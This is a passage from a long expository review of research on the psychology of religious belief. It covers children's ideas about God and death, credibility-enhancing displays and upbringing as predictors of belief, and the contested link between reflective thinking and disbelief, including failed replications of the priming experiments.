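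Other researchers found the opposite trend with age. Paul Harris and Marta Giménez, also working in Spain, and Rita Astuti and Harris, working in Madagascar, found that older children were more likely than younger ones to say that the mind continues after death. Children also said so more often when the story described the death in religious rather than medical terms. These results suggest that children first understand death as an end and later learn the idea of an afterlife, which they apply only in some settings. Bering's youngest children may also have found it hard to say what a puppet can no longer do. Someone who still attributes feelings to a dead character in a story has not necessarily formed a belief about death.

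Jung, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Mom Knows More than a Little Ghost*, tested whether children credit the dead with special knowledge, as many ghost stories do. They told Korean children aged four to six about a mouse called Squeeky, who puts his ball in a yellow box and sets off for his grandmother's house. While he is away, his younger sibling moves the ball. In one version Squeeky arrives safely, and in the other an alligator eats him and he goes to heaven. If children think the dead can see everything, they should say that the dead Squeeky knows where the ball is now.

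Of the 114 children, 27 failed comprehension questions, which left 42 who heard that Squeeky lived and 45 who heard that he died. The researchers found no clear difference between answers about the living and the dead Squeeky. Older children tended to credit Squeeky's living mother with knowing more than the dead mouse. Jung and colleagues conclude that children are not predisposed to give the dead supernatural minds and must learn the idea from their culture. With so few children in each group, they could have missed a small difference, but they had also made the idea easier to think of by mentioning heaven and telling every child that God is invisible and sees us.

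### What God knows

In Barrett's best-known experiment with children, he, Rebekah Richert and Amanda Driesenga (2001) showed American children aged three to eight, from Protestant families, a cracker box that turned out to contain pebbles. They then asked what someone who had not looked inside would think was in it. Three-year-olds usually said pebbles, because children of that age have trouble understanding that other people can believe something false. From the age of four, more and more children said crackers. When asked about God, children of every age said he would know about the pebbles.

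Barrett and his colleagues suggested that children may begin by assuming that others know everything, and then learn that people, including their mothers, do not. They would not have to unlearn this assumption about God, so on this view a small child can understand an all-knowing being more easily than an ordinary person. Nicola Knight and others later reported similar results with Yukatec Maya children in Mexico.

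The youngest children's answers have a simpler explanation. They had just seen the pebbles, and children that age tend to assume that everyone knows what they know. Jung and colleagues report that three- and four-year-olds said that God, a bear, a snake and a tree would all know what was in the box. Their answers about God therefore do not show that they understood divine knowledge.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing a child a closed container without letting her look inside. She then has no knowledge of her own to attribute to God, so if she says he knows what is in it, she must be thinking of him as special. Jonathan Lane and others, who used such tests or compared children in narrower age bands, found that children at first treat God's knowledge much like a person's. They come to see him as all-knowing at about five, once they understand the limits of human minds.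 The Korean children also distinguished God's knowledge from ordinary people's more as they grew older. If the idea of an all-knowing being came first, younger children should have made this distinction at least as well.

### Would Tarzan believe in God?

In 2013 Konika Banerjee and Paul Bloom asked whether Tarzan, raised by apes, would come to believe in God, an afterlife or a creator on his own. They argued that he would not. They accepted that people share mental tendencies that make religious ideas appealing, but saw no good evidence that children produce such ideas unaided. In their view, religious belief depends on culture to arise.

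Barrett replied that he agreed about Tarzan. A child without human company would not develop normally, so we could learn little from him about people in general, just as his failure to speak would not show that humans have no talent for language. Barrett cares more about why an idea spreads once somebody has it. He also quotes Pascal Boyer, who once said that one child growing up alone would not invent a religion but two growing up together very well might.

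Barrett disputes the claim that children never come up with such ideas. He cites the psychologist Marjorie Taylor, who found that about half of preschool children have an invisible friend, and Bradley Wigger, who found that children often credit these friends with unusual knowledge. But Kelemen, who also discusses Taylor's research, notes that American children seem to know that their invisible friends are made up, while religious adults think that their gods are real. Imaginary friends therefore show that young children can easily think about beings they cannot see, but not that children come to believe in such beings without hearing about them from adults.

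Two studies by Kathleen Corriveau, Eva Chen and Paul Harris, published in 2015, give more direct evidence about what children believe. They told American five- and six-year-olds short stories and asked whether the main character was real or made up. All the children thought characters in ordinary stories were real. When the story contained a miracle by God, children who went to church or to a religious school mostly said the character was real, and children who did neither mostly said he was fictional. If children were naturally inclined to accept divine intervention, the secular children should have found these stories easier to believe.

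The religious children were also more likely than the secular ones to think that characters in stories about magic were real. Corriveau and her colleagues suggest that religious teaching makes children more willing to accept that impossible things can happen. But the children weren't randomly assigned to a religious upbringing, so their families may have differed in other ways. A child can also reject a particular miracle story and still find the idea of a god appealing, so the result counts more against the claim that children come to believe unaided than against the claim that they learn belief easily.

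### Thirty-nine groups

Most of these experiments involved small numbers of children from a few countries, and researchers asked different questions in each place. This makes it hard to know whether results from Boston and Seoul differ because of the children or because of the test. The Developing Belief Network, an international group of researchers, is trying to solve this by giving the same tasks to children from 39 cultural and religious groups across 17 countries and 13 languages.

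Kara Weisman and other members published the plan for the first round in 2024. Children aged four to ten do nine tasks about how they think of God and other supernatural beings and how they understand belonging to a religion. Their parents fill in a long questionnaire, and the researchers record a conversation between parent and child. The plan includes the materials for six American groups: Protestants, Catholics, Latter-day Saints, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

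The recorded conversations may be the most useful part, since earlier researchers mostly had to guess what children had heard at home. If young children in very different religions start with similar ideas about what God can know, and then move towards what their parents believe, that would support a shared starting point. If their ideas differ as soon as they can answer the questions, that would suggest the ideas come from teaching. The 2024 publication describes methods and reports no findings on either possibility.

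### The experiment nobody can run

To settle the question, researchers would have to raise a group of children with affection, company and a full language, but without any mention of gods, spirits, souls or an afterlife, and see what they came to believe. No parent could reasonably agree to this, and no ethics committee would allow it. It would also be nearly impossible to do properly, because the adults would have to keep out every book, song, festival and figure of speech that refers to the supernatural, and answer the children's questions about death without hinting at what anyone else believes. Isolating the children completely would be simpler, but it would harm them and cause the same abnormal development that makes Tarzan a poor test.

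Barrett therefore relies on four kinds of indirect evidence. First, similar ideas appear in cultures that seem to have developed them independently. Second, some ideas appear early in childhood, before teaching can easily explain them. Third, children's ideas change with age in ways that their surroundings do not explain. Fourth, people also use the mental abilities involved in religion for other things. The experiments with children bear mostly on the second and third kinds. They provide fairly good evidence that children readily see purposes, but much weaker evidence that they believe early in an all-knowing God or in life after death.

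A few historical cases come closer to the missing experiment. In 1892 the psychologist William James published the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf teacher in California who had no language except gestures until he went to school. As a small boy in San Francisco, d'Estrella had decided that a great strong man behind the hills threw the sun into the sky every morning as a ball of fire and caught it again every evening. Kelemen's theory would lead us to expect a child to explain nature this way, by what people do. But d'Estrella was writing as an educated adult about his thoughts from many years earlier, and as a boy he had lived among people who went to church, even if he could not ask them why.

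## From 2009: upbringing and example as rival explanations

As far as anyone knows, d'Estrella was the only person who ever believed in the strong man behind the hills. Most religious people believe in a god whom their parents or neighbours already worship. The by-product account has difficulty explaining this, because the mental abilities that make gods easy to think of are much the same everywhere. For example, a Catholic in Manila can read and remember the myths about Zeus without believing in him.

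### The Zeus problem

In *The Zeus Problem*, Gervais and Henrich (2010) raised this objection to Justin Barrett's attempt to explain why people worship God but not Santa Claus. Barrett argued in 2008 that a successful god breaks a few ordinary expectations, has a mind, knows things that matter to people, acts in the world in ways they can detect, and gives them a reason to perform rituals. Santa lacks some of these features.

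Zeus has all five features. He throws lightning and knows when storms are coming, and the Greeks sacrificed animals to him for centuries. The myths still describe him the same way, yet hardly anybody worships him now. A bias that everyone shares cannot explain why Greeks believed in him then and do not today.

Gervais and Henrich think Santa Claus illustrates the same point. His abilities stay the same as children stop believing in him, but other people's behaviour changes. Parents stop leaving out milk and cookies, and friends stop talking about what he brought them.

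A few people do worship Zeus today. Cognition and Culture's *The Zeus problem revisited* mentions followers of Hellenic polytheism, a modern revival of ancient Greek religion. They are too few to remove the problem, but they show that people can come to believe in a god their society treats as a myth.

Gervais and Henrich accept that memorable content may explain why some ideas, such as gods and folk tales, become widespread. But they argue that whether people believe an idea depends on who else holds it. People tend to adopt the beliefs of the majority, of successful or admired individuals, and of those whose behaviour shows that they mean what they say.

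### Why actions persuade

Joseph Henrich had worked out the last of these influences a year earlier in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, which begins with the problem of deception. Before humans had language, they learned by watching one another, so a man who wanted others to eat a bad food had to eat it himself. With language, people could deceive others at little risk to themselves. Someone who thinks that blue mushrooms cause illness can tell everyone they are delicious, and a man who wants pigs can claim that the ancestors speak through him and require one from every house. Henrich argues that natural selection therefore favoured learners who compared people's words with their actions.

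Bayes' rule shows why the comparison helps. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a man believes his own praise of the mushrooms and that he is lying. Liars praise them as readily as honest people do, so the praise tells her nothing. But suppose that 80% of people who think the mushrooms are safe would eat one, and only 2% of people who think they are poisonous. If the man eats one, then:

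P(sincere | eats) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.4 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.98

Psychologists now call such an act a credibility-enhancing display, or CRED. It is often costly, but it counts as a CRED because someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to do it. Religious examples include fasting, giving a tenth of one's income to a church and taking a vow of celibacy. Henrich also built a mathematical model in which a belief and a costly practice sustain each other, because the practice convinces learners, who then perform it themselves.

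A credibility-enhancing display (CRED) is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. If a man eats a mushroom to show that it is safe and he is mistaken, everyone will soon see him fall ill. Nobody can check in the same way whether fasting pleases God. A child who trusts her parents' example is using a good rule for learning about food, but the same rule will lead her to Islam in one family and Catholicism in another.

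Henrich supports the theory with older experiments that other psychologists had run for other reasons. In 1975 Lawrence Harper and Karen Sanders visited children aged one to four at home and offered them an unfamiliar food. 25% of the children tried it when the visitor only said that it was something to eat, compared with 75% when she was also eating some as she said so.

Several research teams tested whether children learn generosity from words or from actions. Children aged 5 to 11 watched someone else play a bowling game and win tokens, which players could exchange for prizes or put in a jar for poor children. Children gave more after seeing the other player give. Only hearing the player say that people ought to give usually had little or no effect. In some studies, the effect of seeing someone give lasted for months.

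Henrich calls this evidence suggestive. A child who sees an adult eat something may learn that it is edible without wondering whether the adult is sincere. The evidence is also about food and charity, not religion. His closest evidence about gods comes from Paul Harris and colleagues, who found that children believe in invisible things that adults act on, such as germs and God, but mostly not in mermaids. The children were more confident about germs than about God, although adults around them acted as if both were real. This fits Henrich's view that people believe in gods despite the strangeness of the idea, not because of it.

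### Parents compared with reflective thinking

In their 2021 survey of 1,417 American adults, Gervais and colleagues compared the main explanations of disbelief. Participants reported how often the people who raised them had attended services, made personal sacrifices for their religion and set a good religious example. They also answered nine reflective-thinking questions like those on the CRT, and questions about mentalizing and how secure they felt in life.

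The table shows how strongly each factor predicted disbelief when the researchers analyzed them together. A weight of 0.28 means a difference of one standard deviation in that factor was associated with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in disbelief.

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fewer religious CREDs in childhood | 0.28 |
| More reflective thinking | 0.13 |
| Weaker mentalizing | 0.05 |
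| Greater sense of security | −0.02 |
| More liberal views on social questions | 0.44 |

In the researchers' model, an otherwise average person who had as little religious example as the questionnaire could record has a 31% chance of being an atheist. An otherwise average person who got every reflection question right has a 20% chance.

Reflective thinking also mattered only for some people. Its weight was 0.26 among those who had seen the fewest religious CREDs as children and −0.01 among those who had seen the most, so in the second group, people who reflected more were no less religious. This could explain how many intelligent people keep their faith. A woman whose parents prayed daily and gave money they could hardly spare has strong evidence that they meant what they taught her, and being good at puzzles does not remove that evidence.

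Upbringing does not fully determine disbelief. Without allowing for the other factors, exposure to fewer CREDs correlated with disbelief at 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. The correlation allows for exceptions such as Francis Collins, who was an atheist as a young man and became a Christian at 27. Social liberalism had a larger weight than any of the four factors the researchers set out to compare. None of the theories they tested predicts this, and while being liberal may lead people to leave a religion, leaving may also make them more liberal.

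It is surprising that security did not predict disbelief, because safer and richer countries are generally less religious. Gervais and colleagues suggest that the effect may take two generations. Parents who feel safe go to church less often, though many still believe, and their children then grow up without seeing much evidence of that belief. *The amoral atheist?* (Ståhl, 2021) reports more favourable evidence on security. Americans and Swedes who felt less threatened were more likely to disbelieve, as were those who had seen fewer CREDs.

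Gervais now ranks upbringing above reflective thinking as an explanation of atheism in general. In *Corrected by collegial commentators* (2025), a reply to critics of his book *Disbelief*, he writes that every study he knows of that compares the two ranks them in this order. He does not deny that some people reason their way out of religion. Byrd, in *Analytic Atheism & Analytic Apostasy Across Cultures*, reports that people who had abandoned a childhood religion were the most reflective, while lifelong atheists, who never had a religion to reason their way out of, were not necessarily more reflective than believers.

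### Twenty-two countries

The survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries also included questions about childhood. In *Childhood predictors of adults’ belief in god, gods, and spiritual forces*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used the answers to see what distinguished adults who believed from those who did not.

Attendance at religious services at age 12 was the strongest predictor of belief. On average across the countries, people who had attended weekly were 1.29 times as likely to believe as people who had never attended. If 60% of those who never attended believed, for example, about 77% of weekly attenders would. The ratio was 1.26 for people who had attended one to three times a month and 1.16 for those who had attended less often.

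Many popular explanations had little support. A good relationship with either parent, divorced parents, poverty, poor health and abuse all had average ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Some factors mattered in particular places. People who had felt like outsiders as children were 1.30 times as likely to believe in Japan and 1.15 times as likely in Sweden, but most countries showed no clear difference.

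Childhood attendance did not predict belief everywhere either. Moon and colleagues found no significant link in any of the five African countries, or in India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Brazil. Part of the reason is that between 97% and 100% of people in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania believe, which leaves little room for a difference. If 97% of those who never attended believe, belief can be at most 100 ÷ 97, or about 1.03, times as common among those who did attend. A child in Kenya who stays at home on Sundays will also meet believers everywhere else, so she has plenty of examples to learn from.

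Attendance is a rough measure of CREDs, because a child at a service sees adults pray and give money but also learns doctrine, makes friends and forms a habit. Moon and colleagues left parents' own attendance out of the analysis because it overlapped too much with other answers. Their study therefore cannot separate the effect of going to services from the effect of having parents who go.

A third large project, Explaining Atheism, surveyed nearly 25,000 people in Brazil, China, Denmark, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to its *Core Research*, the team tested more than two dozen proposed causes of disbelief. In October 2024, Brunel University of London's *Study explains global rise in atheism* reported interim results that parental upbringing and society's expectations had the strongest influence on belief in God, and that there was little support for intelligence,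 fear of death or a need for structure as explanations. Having parents who opposed religion made little difference to whether children believed in God, but a large difference to whether they thought religion morally wrong.

The announcement gave no effect sizes, so its results are hard to compare with the finding that intelligent people are slightly less religious. Jonathan Lanman, who led the project, said it is untrue that people believe because they are less intelligent. A correlation of about −0.2 is compatible with a weaker claim, that intelligence explains little of the variation in religious belief.

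### What memories of childhood cannot show

All three projects asked adults about their childhood, and present beliefs may affect what people remember. A man who has left the church may recall his parents as half-hearted, while his sister, who still attends, remembers them as devout. Moon and colleagues reason that this could explain their whole result only if belief distorted memory at least as strongly as attendance appears to predict belief. That seems unlikely, but a smaller distortion could still exaggerate the result. Gervais and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured CREDs, because people described their parents' religion and their own in the same questionnaire, whereas reflective thinking was measured by a test with right and wrong answers.

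Another difficulty is that parents pass on genes as well as an example. If an inherited trait inclines people towards religion, devout parents will tend to have devout children even if their example has no effect. Twin studies can separate the two influences because identical twins share more of their genes than other twins do. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were then and how religious they had been when growing up. Shared upbringing accounted for 56% of the variation in adolescence but only 18% in adulthood, while the share due to genes rose from 12% to 44%. Upbringing may therefore matter less in the long run than the simple comparisons suggest.

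Moon and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to produce the whole link between weekly attendance and belief. It would have to make weekly attendance and adult belief each about 1.9 times as likely, after allowing for everything they had measured. The calculation does not establish whether such a cause exists.

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to devout or indifferent parents, but they can follow families over many years and record what parents do at the time. This would avoid relying on people's memories of their upbringing, though it would not separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes.

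Upbringing does not explain how belief in gods first arose. For that, the theory needs something like the by-product account, which Gervais and Henrich intend it to supplement. The two accounts conflict mainly over why some people disbelieve. Barrett and Pascal Boyer both described disbelief as usually taking mental effort. If Gervais and Henrich are right, a child who sees no one act as if a god exists will grow up a nonbeliever without any effort.

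### How many people have no religion

Secular populations are a test of the claim that humans are innately religious. Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that 1.9 billion people, about 24% of the world's population, had no religious affiliation in 2020, up from about 23% in 2010. The share grew slowly because people without a religion are older on average and have fewer children, which nearly cancelled out the large number of people who left a religion.

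Many people leave the religion they grew up in, though the share varies widely by country. Pew found that about half of South Korean adults had changed their religious identity since childhood, but no more than 5% of adults in India and Nigeria had. In the United States the figure was 35% in 2023 and 2024, and six people had left Christianity for every one who had joined it. These changes are hard to explain by upbringing alone, since many of these people had religious parents. They are also hard to reconcile with the view that religion comes naturally to everyone and cannot easily be lost.

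People without a religious affiliation are not necessarily atheists, and surveys may undercount atheists because some prefer not to disclose their disbelief. In the United States, about 3% of people call themselves atheists when asked directly, but one indirect method put the share who do not believe in God at about 26%. Respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones, so nobody has to state their disbelief directly. Gervais and colleagues suspect that the world may have as many as two billion atheists, but this figure depends on very few indirect estimates.

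The definition of belief also changes the result. Explaining Atheism reported that atheists now outnumber believers in God in the United Kingdom, yet 54% of British people in the 22-country survey believed in God, gods or spiritual forces. Both findings can be true, because someone may believe in a spiritual force but not in God. Explaining Atheism also found that most atheists and agnostics hold some supernatural belief.

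That last finding might suggest that a natural tendency to believe survives the loss of religion, but Gervais objects that these beliefs have cultural support too. A child in a secular family still hears that her dead cat has gone to a better place, and sees ghosts and an afterlife in cartoons.

### A longing for God

Some religious writers claim that everyone has a "God-shaped hole", a longing that only faith can satisfy. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued against this in January 2026, and Why Evolution Is True's *Paul Bloom* (2026) quotes much of his essay. Bloom sees no good account of how such a longing could have evolved. Hunger and curiosity helped our ancestors survive, but it is unclear how a yearning for the transcendent would have helped them. He also knows of no evidence that children express a spiritual longing without first seeing it in others, and notes that the children of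 secular parents are usually secular.

His most direct evidence comes from Ryan Burge and the theologian Tony Jones, who studied Americans without a religion. They identified a group they call the Dones, about 33 million people, 99% of whom seldom or never pray. Jones reports that these people do not miss religion. Their scores for mental health and well-being were only a couple of points below those of unaffiliated people who are more religious in practice.

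This is good evidence against a universal longing. Someone could reply that the Dones have such a longing without knowing it, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

Bloom still thinks religion is a natural product of the human mind. He bets that if children grew up on a desert island, their descendants would have a religion after a few dozen generations. This is compatible with his 2013 argument that Tarzan would not come to believe in God, because over time a society can invent and pass on ideas that one person would not. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes Why Evolution Is True, thinks the decline of religion and the existence of unbelievers refute Bloom's idea. They would refute it only if "natural" meant inevitable, which Bloom does not claim.

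### Atheists who seem to favour belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the phrase "belief in belief" for the view that belief in God is good, which a person can hold without believing in God. In *Belief in belief*, Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) tested whether people in secular countries hold this view intuitively. They surveyed people in Canada, China, Czechia, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Viet Nam.

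Their method relies on an effect discovered by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In his original story, a company director approves a plan only to make money, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the plan harms the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally. When it helps, most say he did not help intentionally, although he cared equally little in both cases. Many researchers conclude that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad.

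Gervais and colleagues replaced the director with a newspaper editor. A journalist offers him a story about religion that will make money and will also lead some readers to believe that God does not exist. The editor says he doesn't care about the effect on readers' beliefs and publishes it, and some readers lose their faith. Other participants read a version in which some readers come to believe in God instead. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the editor had intended the change in belief. If people think that losing faith is worse than gaining it, they should say yes more often when readers lose their faith.

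Participants were more likely to say yes when the story involved new atheists rather than new believers, with odds 1.42 times as high. If 20% of people said yes about new believers, for example, about 26% would say yes about new atheists. The ratio was highest in the United Kingdom, at 1.80, and there was practically no difference in Viet Nam, at 1.02. Participants who said they did not believe in God showed the pattern about as strongly as everyone else. The researchers excluded nearly 1,600 people who had failed an attention check, which left a final sample of 3,804.

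Quillien (2025), in *Intention judgments are not a reliable measure of intuitive preferences*, objects that people do not always see bad outcomes as more intentional. In one earlier experiment, the head of a company in Nazi Germany could adopt a policy that would make it easier to send people to concentration camps. Participants were more inclined to say he acted intentionally when he refused than when he complied. In another, a man guesses a ten-digit code by luck. People said he acted intentionally if the code stopped a nuclear reactor from exploding, but not if it won him a lottery. The atheism study's reasoning would imply that these participants prefer concentration camps and nuclear explosions.

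The Nazi example suggests another explanation of the editor's case. Refusing an order that others obey reveals more about a person's intentions than obeying it does. Participants may therefore have seen more intention in the creation of atheists because it goes against what society expects, whatever they thought of atheism. Gervais and colleagues considered this in their original paper but thought it unlikely, because they had found the effect in countries where few people expect others to be religious.

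Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Quillien*, agree that several things can influence such judgments. They point to their earlier study of 13 countries, in which people, including atheists, intuitively assumed that a serial killer was more likely to be an atheist than a believer. That supports the idea that atheism has a bad reputation even among atheists. But a person can distrust atheists without thinking that the world would be better with more believers, a distinction the original paper makes. Given Quillien's objection, the main result still shows how people judge the editor, but it is weak evidence of what they prefer.

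Gervais and colleagues reject the idea that the preference, if real, shows that religion is innate and that atheists remain believers underneath, partly because the effect varies so much between countries. They think that centuries of religious teaching linked faith with goodness, and that people still absorb the link from the culture around them after they stop going to church. Variation between countries does not rule out an innate tendency, since culture could strengthen or weaken one. But even an innate preference for belief would not make atheists secret believers, because preferring belief is not the same as believing in God.

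Henrich's theory also implies that such a preference would do little to sustain religion. Parents who think faith is good for children but never pray are like the players who praised giving but kept their tokens, and the children who watched those players mostly ignored what they said.

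## From 2012: whether reflective thinking lowers belief in God

People with the same religious upbringing may disagree about God because some stop to check what they learned and others do not. In 2012 three teams of psychologists reported evidence for an idea of this kind, finding that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) believed in God less. Two of the teams also reported experiments in which changing how people thought changed their belief. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the correlation, though it is small, and have mostly failed to repeat the experiments.

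### Why reflection might weaken belief

The hypothesis combines the by-product account with the two-process theory of thinking. If people easily sense minds and purposes behind events, the idea of a god may feel right before they examine it. Most people don't question that feeling, but people who habitually check their first answers sometimes will, and some of them will decide it isn't well founded.

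*Cross-cultural support for a link between analytic thinking and disbelief in God* (Stagnaro, Ross and colleagues, 2019) describes two forms of the hypothesis. Amitai Shenhav, David Rand and Joshua Greene, one of the 2012 teams, argued that religious ideas are especially intuitive. Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues, another 2012 team, thought religious ideas need not be. In their view, people have to accept a claim briefly to understand it and can reject it only afterwards, so someone who seldom checks claims will keep believing more of what the people around her say, whatever the subject. The two forms are hard to tell apart because most children hear about God long before they are old enough to take part in psychological tests.

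### The correlations of 2012

Shenhav's team counted intuitive wrong answers, such as ten cents for the ball. Among 882 people, those who gave more of them tended to believe more strongly in God (*r* = 0.18). Pennycook's team counted correct answers and found stronger correlations with religious belief, −0.33 among 181 people and −0.29 among 267. Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) tested 179 people and found correlations between −0.15 and −0.22, depending on how they measured religion.

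Pennycook's team also used puzzles with no arithmetic. In a puzzle of this type, a study includes 995 nurses and five doctors. Paul, a participant chosen at random, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. He sounds like a doctor, but he is far more likely to be a nurse. People who based their answers to such puzzles on the group sizes also tended to be less religious.

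None of this establishes that reflection lowers belief. Someone who leaves a church that discourages doubt may get used to questioning things afterwards, and schooling or temperament could affect both reflection and belief. To find out, researchers have to change how much people reflect and see whether their belief changes.

### *The Thinker* and the discus thrower

Gervais and Norenzayan tried to prompt reflective thinking in four experiments by priming, which means giving people a brief cue meant to put them in a certain frame of mind. In the first, 26 participants looked at photographs of Rodin's statue *The Thinker*, and 31 looked at *Discobolus*, an ancient Greek statue of a man throwing a discus. Everyone then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average was 41.4 after *The Thinker* and 61.6 after *Discobolus*.

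In the next two experiments, participants rearranged jumbled words into sentences. According to Scientific American's *How Critical Thinkers Lose Their Faith in God*, the sentences contained words such as "analyze" and "reason" for some people and "hammer" and "shoes" for others. In the last experiment, some participants read a questionnaire in hard-to-read type, which Gervais and Norenzayan expected to slow them down. These participants scored almost two points lower on a belief scale from 3 to 21, according to Scientific American's *Losing Your Religion*.

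Shenhav's team asked people to write about a time when intuition or careful reasoning had turned out well or badly. Those whose stories favoured intuition reported stronger belief in God.

The statue's effect was suspiciously large. Suppose that the correlation between reflection and belief is −0.18, roughly the average of later studies, and that it exists only because reflection lowers belief. One standard deviation more reflection would then lower belief by 0.18 standard deviations. The photographs of *The Thinker* lowered it by 0.59, which would require an increase in reflection of:

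0.59 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

That would turn a person of average reflectiveness into the most reflective of about 2,000 people, after two minutes of looking at a statue.

### The replication

Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated the statue experiment with 941 students at three American colleges and workers on an online marketplace. Gervais checked their materials, and they published their plan before collecting any data. The table gives average belief in God.

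| Where | After *Discobolus* | After *The Thinker* | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 61.6 | 41.4 | −0.59 |
| Online | 50.6 | 48.1 | −0.06 |
| Community college | 66.7 | 65.9 | −0.02 |
| Catholic university | 76.6 | 78.8 | 0.06 |
| Lutheran university | 76.9 | 87.4 | 0.38 |

Overall, people who saw *The Thinker* believed very slightly more, the opposite of the predicted effect (*d* = 0.07). The plausible values ranged from −0.12 to 0.25, which excludes a drop like the original one. Careless participants do not explain the failure. The same people also took part in an experiment on a well-known reasoning error, in which people who imagine a gambler rolling three sixes assume that he has been playing for longer, and they made the error about as strongly as expected (*d* = 0.35).

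The cues may not have made people think harder. Gervais and Norenzayan had tested two of them on groups of 40 and found large improvements in reasoning, with a *d* of 0.86 for the statue and 1.04 for the sentences. Sanchez and colleagues cite much larger studies by others, which used the CRT. In those studies, the statue changed scores by −0.04 standard deviations among 247 people, the sentences by 0.03 among 846, and the hard-to-read type by −0.01 among 7,367. If the cues do not increase reflection, neither the original experiments nor their replications can show how reflection affects belief.

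FORRT's *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a second failure, in 2018, to repeat the work of Gervais and Norenzayan. A preregistered attempt to repeat the Shenhav team's experiment also failed in 2020. But Turkish researchers reported in 2016 that the jumbled sentences did lower belief among their students.

### Better ways to make people reflect

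A fair test needs a method that does increase reflection. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research challenges the idea that logical thinking diminishes religious belief* that Luz Acera Martini and Esteban Freidin looked for one in Argentina. They first compared methods on 455 students. The jumbled sentences again made no difference to CRT scores, but training worked. In the training, students answered questions that invite common errors and then read why the tempting answer was wrong.

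They then gave the training to some of a new group of 938 students and compared their religious belief with that of the rest. They found no difference, either in general faith or in how readily students attributed particular events to miracles. The result was the same whether or not students thought science and religion conflict.

This is the best experiment so far, but it could not have detected a small effect. The training improved reflection only modestly. If it did so by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of −0.18 is causal, belief should fall by:

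0.3 × 0.18 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

Researchers would need about 11,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a short spell of careful thinking noticeably reduces faith, but not the claim that a lifelong habit of checking one's intuitions gradually weakens it.

Onurcan Yilmaz and Ozan Isler used time limits instead of training to vary how much participants reflected. Some had to say quickly how strongly they believed in God, and others had to think first. Yilmaz and Isler expected reflection to lower belief, but in *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers* they report that belief rose. The change came mainly from non-believers, who became less sure that there is no God. An atheist might give a slightly higher answer after reflecting, which raises the average without making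 anyone religious. Reflection may therefore make people less certain of whatever they already think.

### Whether the test changes the answer

Taking the CRT might itself put people in a doubting mood. In 2015 Finley and two colleagues gave the test to 410 people before asking them about religion and to another 410 afterwards. The correlation between CRT scores and belief in supernatural beings was −0.19 in the first group and only −0.03 in the second. The researchers suggested that solving the puzzles had temporarily suppressed belief, and that reflective people might not be less religious in everyday life.

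Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2016) measured belief and reasoning separately in *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*. More than 1,000 Canadian students rated their belief in things such as heaven, angels and miracles in a general survey. They later signed up for a reasoning study that never mentioned the survey, and nearly all of them took part on a different day. Reasoning scores and belief correlated at −0.22, and the puzzles could not have produced this correlation because the students had already rated their beliefs.

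Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, tested the other half of the claim, that doing the puzzles lowers belief. They randomly assigned 7,771 students to do the puzzles either before or after rating their belief. Average belief was 50.4 out of 100 when the puzzles came first and 51.6 when they came second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

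### How strong is the correlation?

Pennycook and colleagues also combined 31 studies with 15,078 participants. The average correlation between CRT scores and religious belief was −0.18, and they found little sign that researchers had left contrary results unpublished. A year later they published a correction (Pennycook, Ross and colleagues, 2017) because they had entered one correlation as −0.09 instead of −0.16. That study had 596 of the 15,078 participants, so the error could have changed the average by only about 0.003.

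The gap looks larger between self-described atheists and religious students. In Pennycook's own studies, the atheists answered nearly 19 percentage points more of the reasoning problems correctly (*d* = 0.72). But students who simply said they had no religion scored about the same as the religious ones. They may not have thought much about religion either way.

Nearly all of these participants were North American. Gervais, van Elk and colleagues (2018), in *Analytic atheism*, therefore tested 3,461 people in 13 countries, and called the link between reflective thinking and disbelief "weak and fickle". Each additional correct answer went with a drop in belief of less than two points on a 100-point scale. The link was clear only in Australia, Singapore and the United States. Gervais, who had helped to start this line of research, now concluded that where people come from may predict their belief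 in God better than how reflectively they think.

Three larger international studies followed in 2025. Michael Stagnaro and Pennycook tested people in 16 countries, and Ghasemi and colleagues tested students in 19. *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures*, by the philosophers Byrd, Stich and Sytsma, analysed a survey that they and others had advertised on Google. All three studies found a small negative link overall.

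| Study | Countries | People | Countries where the link was absent, reversed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervais and colleagues | 13 | 3,461 | Czech Republic, Netherlands, New Zealand; reversed in the United Kingdom |
| Stagnaro and Pennycook | 16 | 20,216 | Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia |
| Byrd and colleagues | 8 | 65,873 | Reversed in India |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | 19 | 7,771 | Hungary, Spain |

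No country appears twice in the last column, which suggests that many of the exceptions are due to chance in sampling. The British reversal came from 150 students, but Stagnaro and colleagues asked 547 British adults the same questions and found a correlation of −0.19. They found −0.18 among 513 Indians. The headcounts can also mislead, since 97% of the people in the largest survey were Americans and its Indian result comes from 560 people.

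Ghasemi and colleagues found an overall correlation of −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief:

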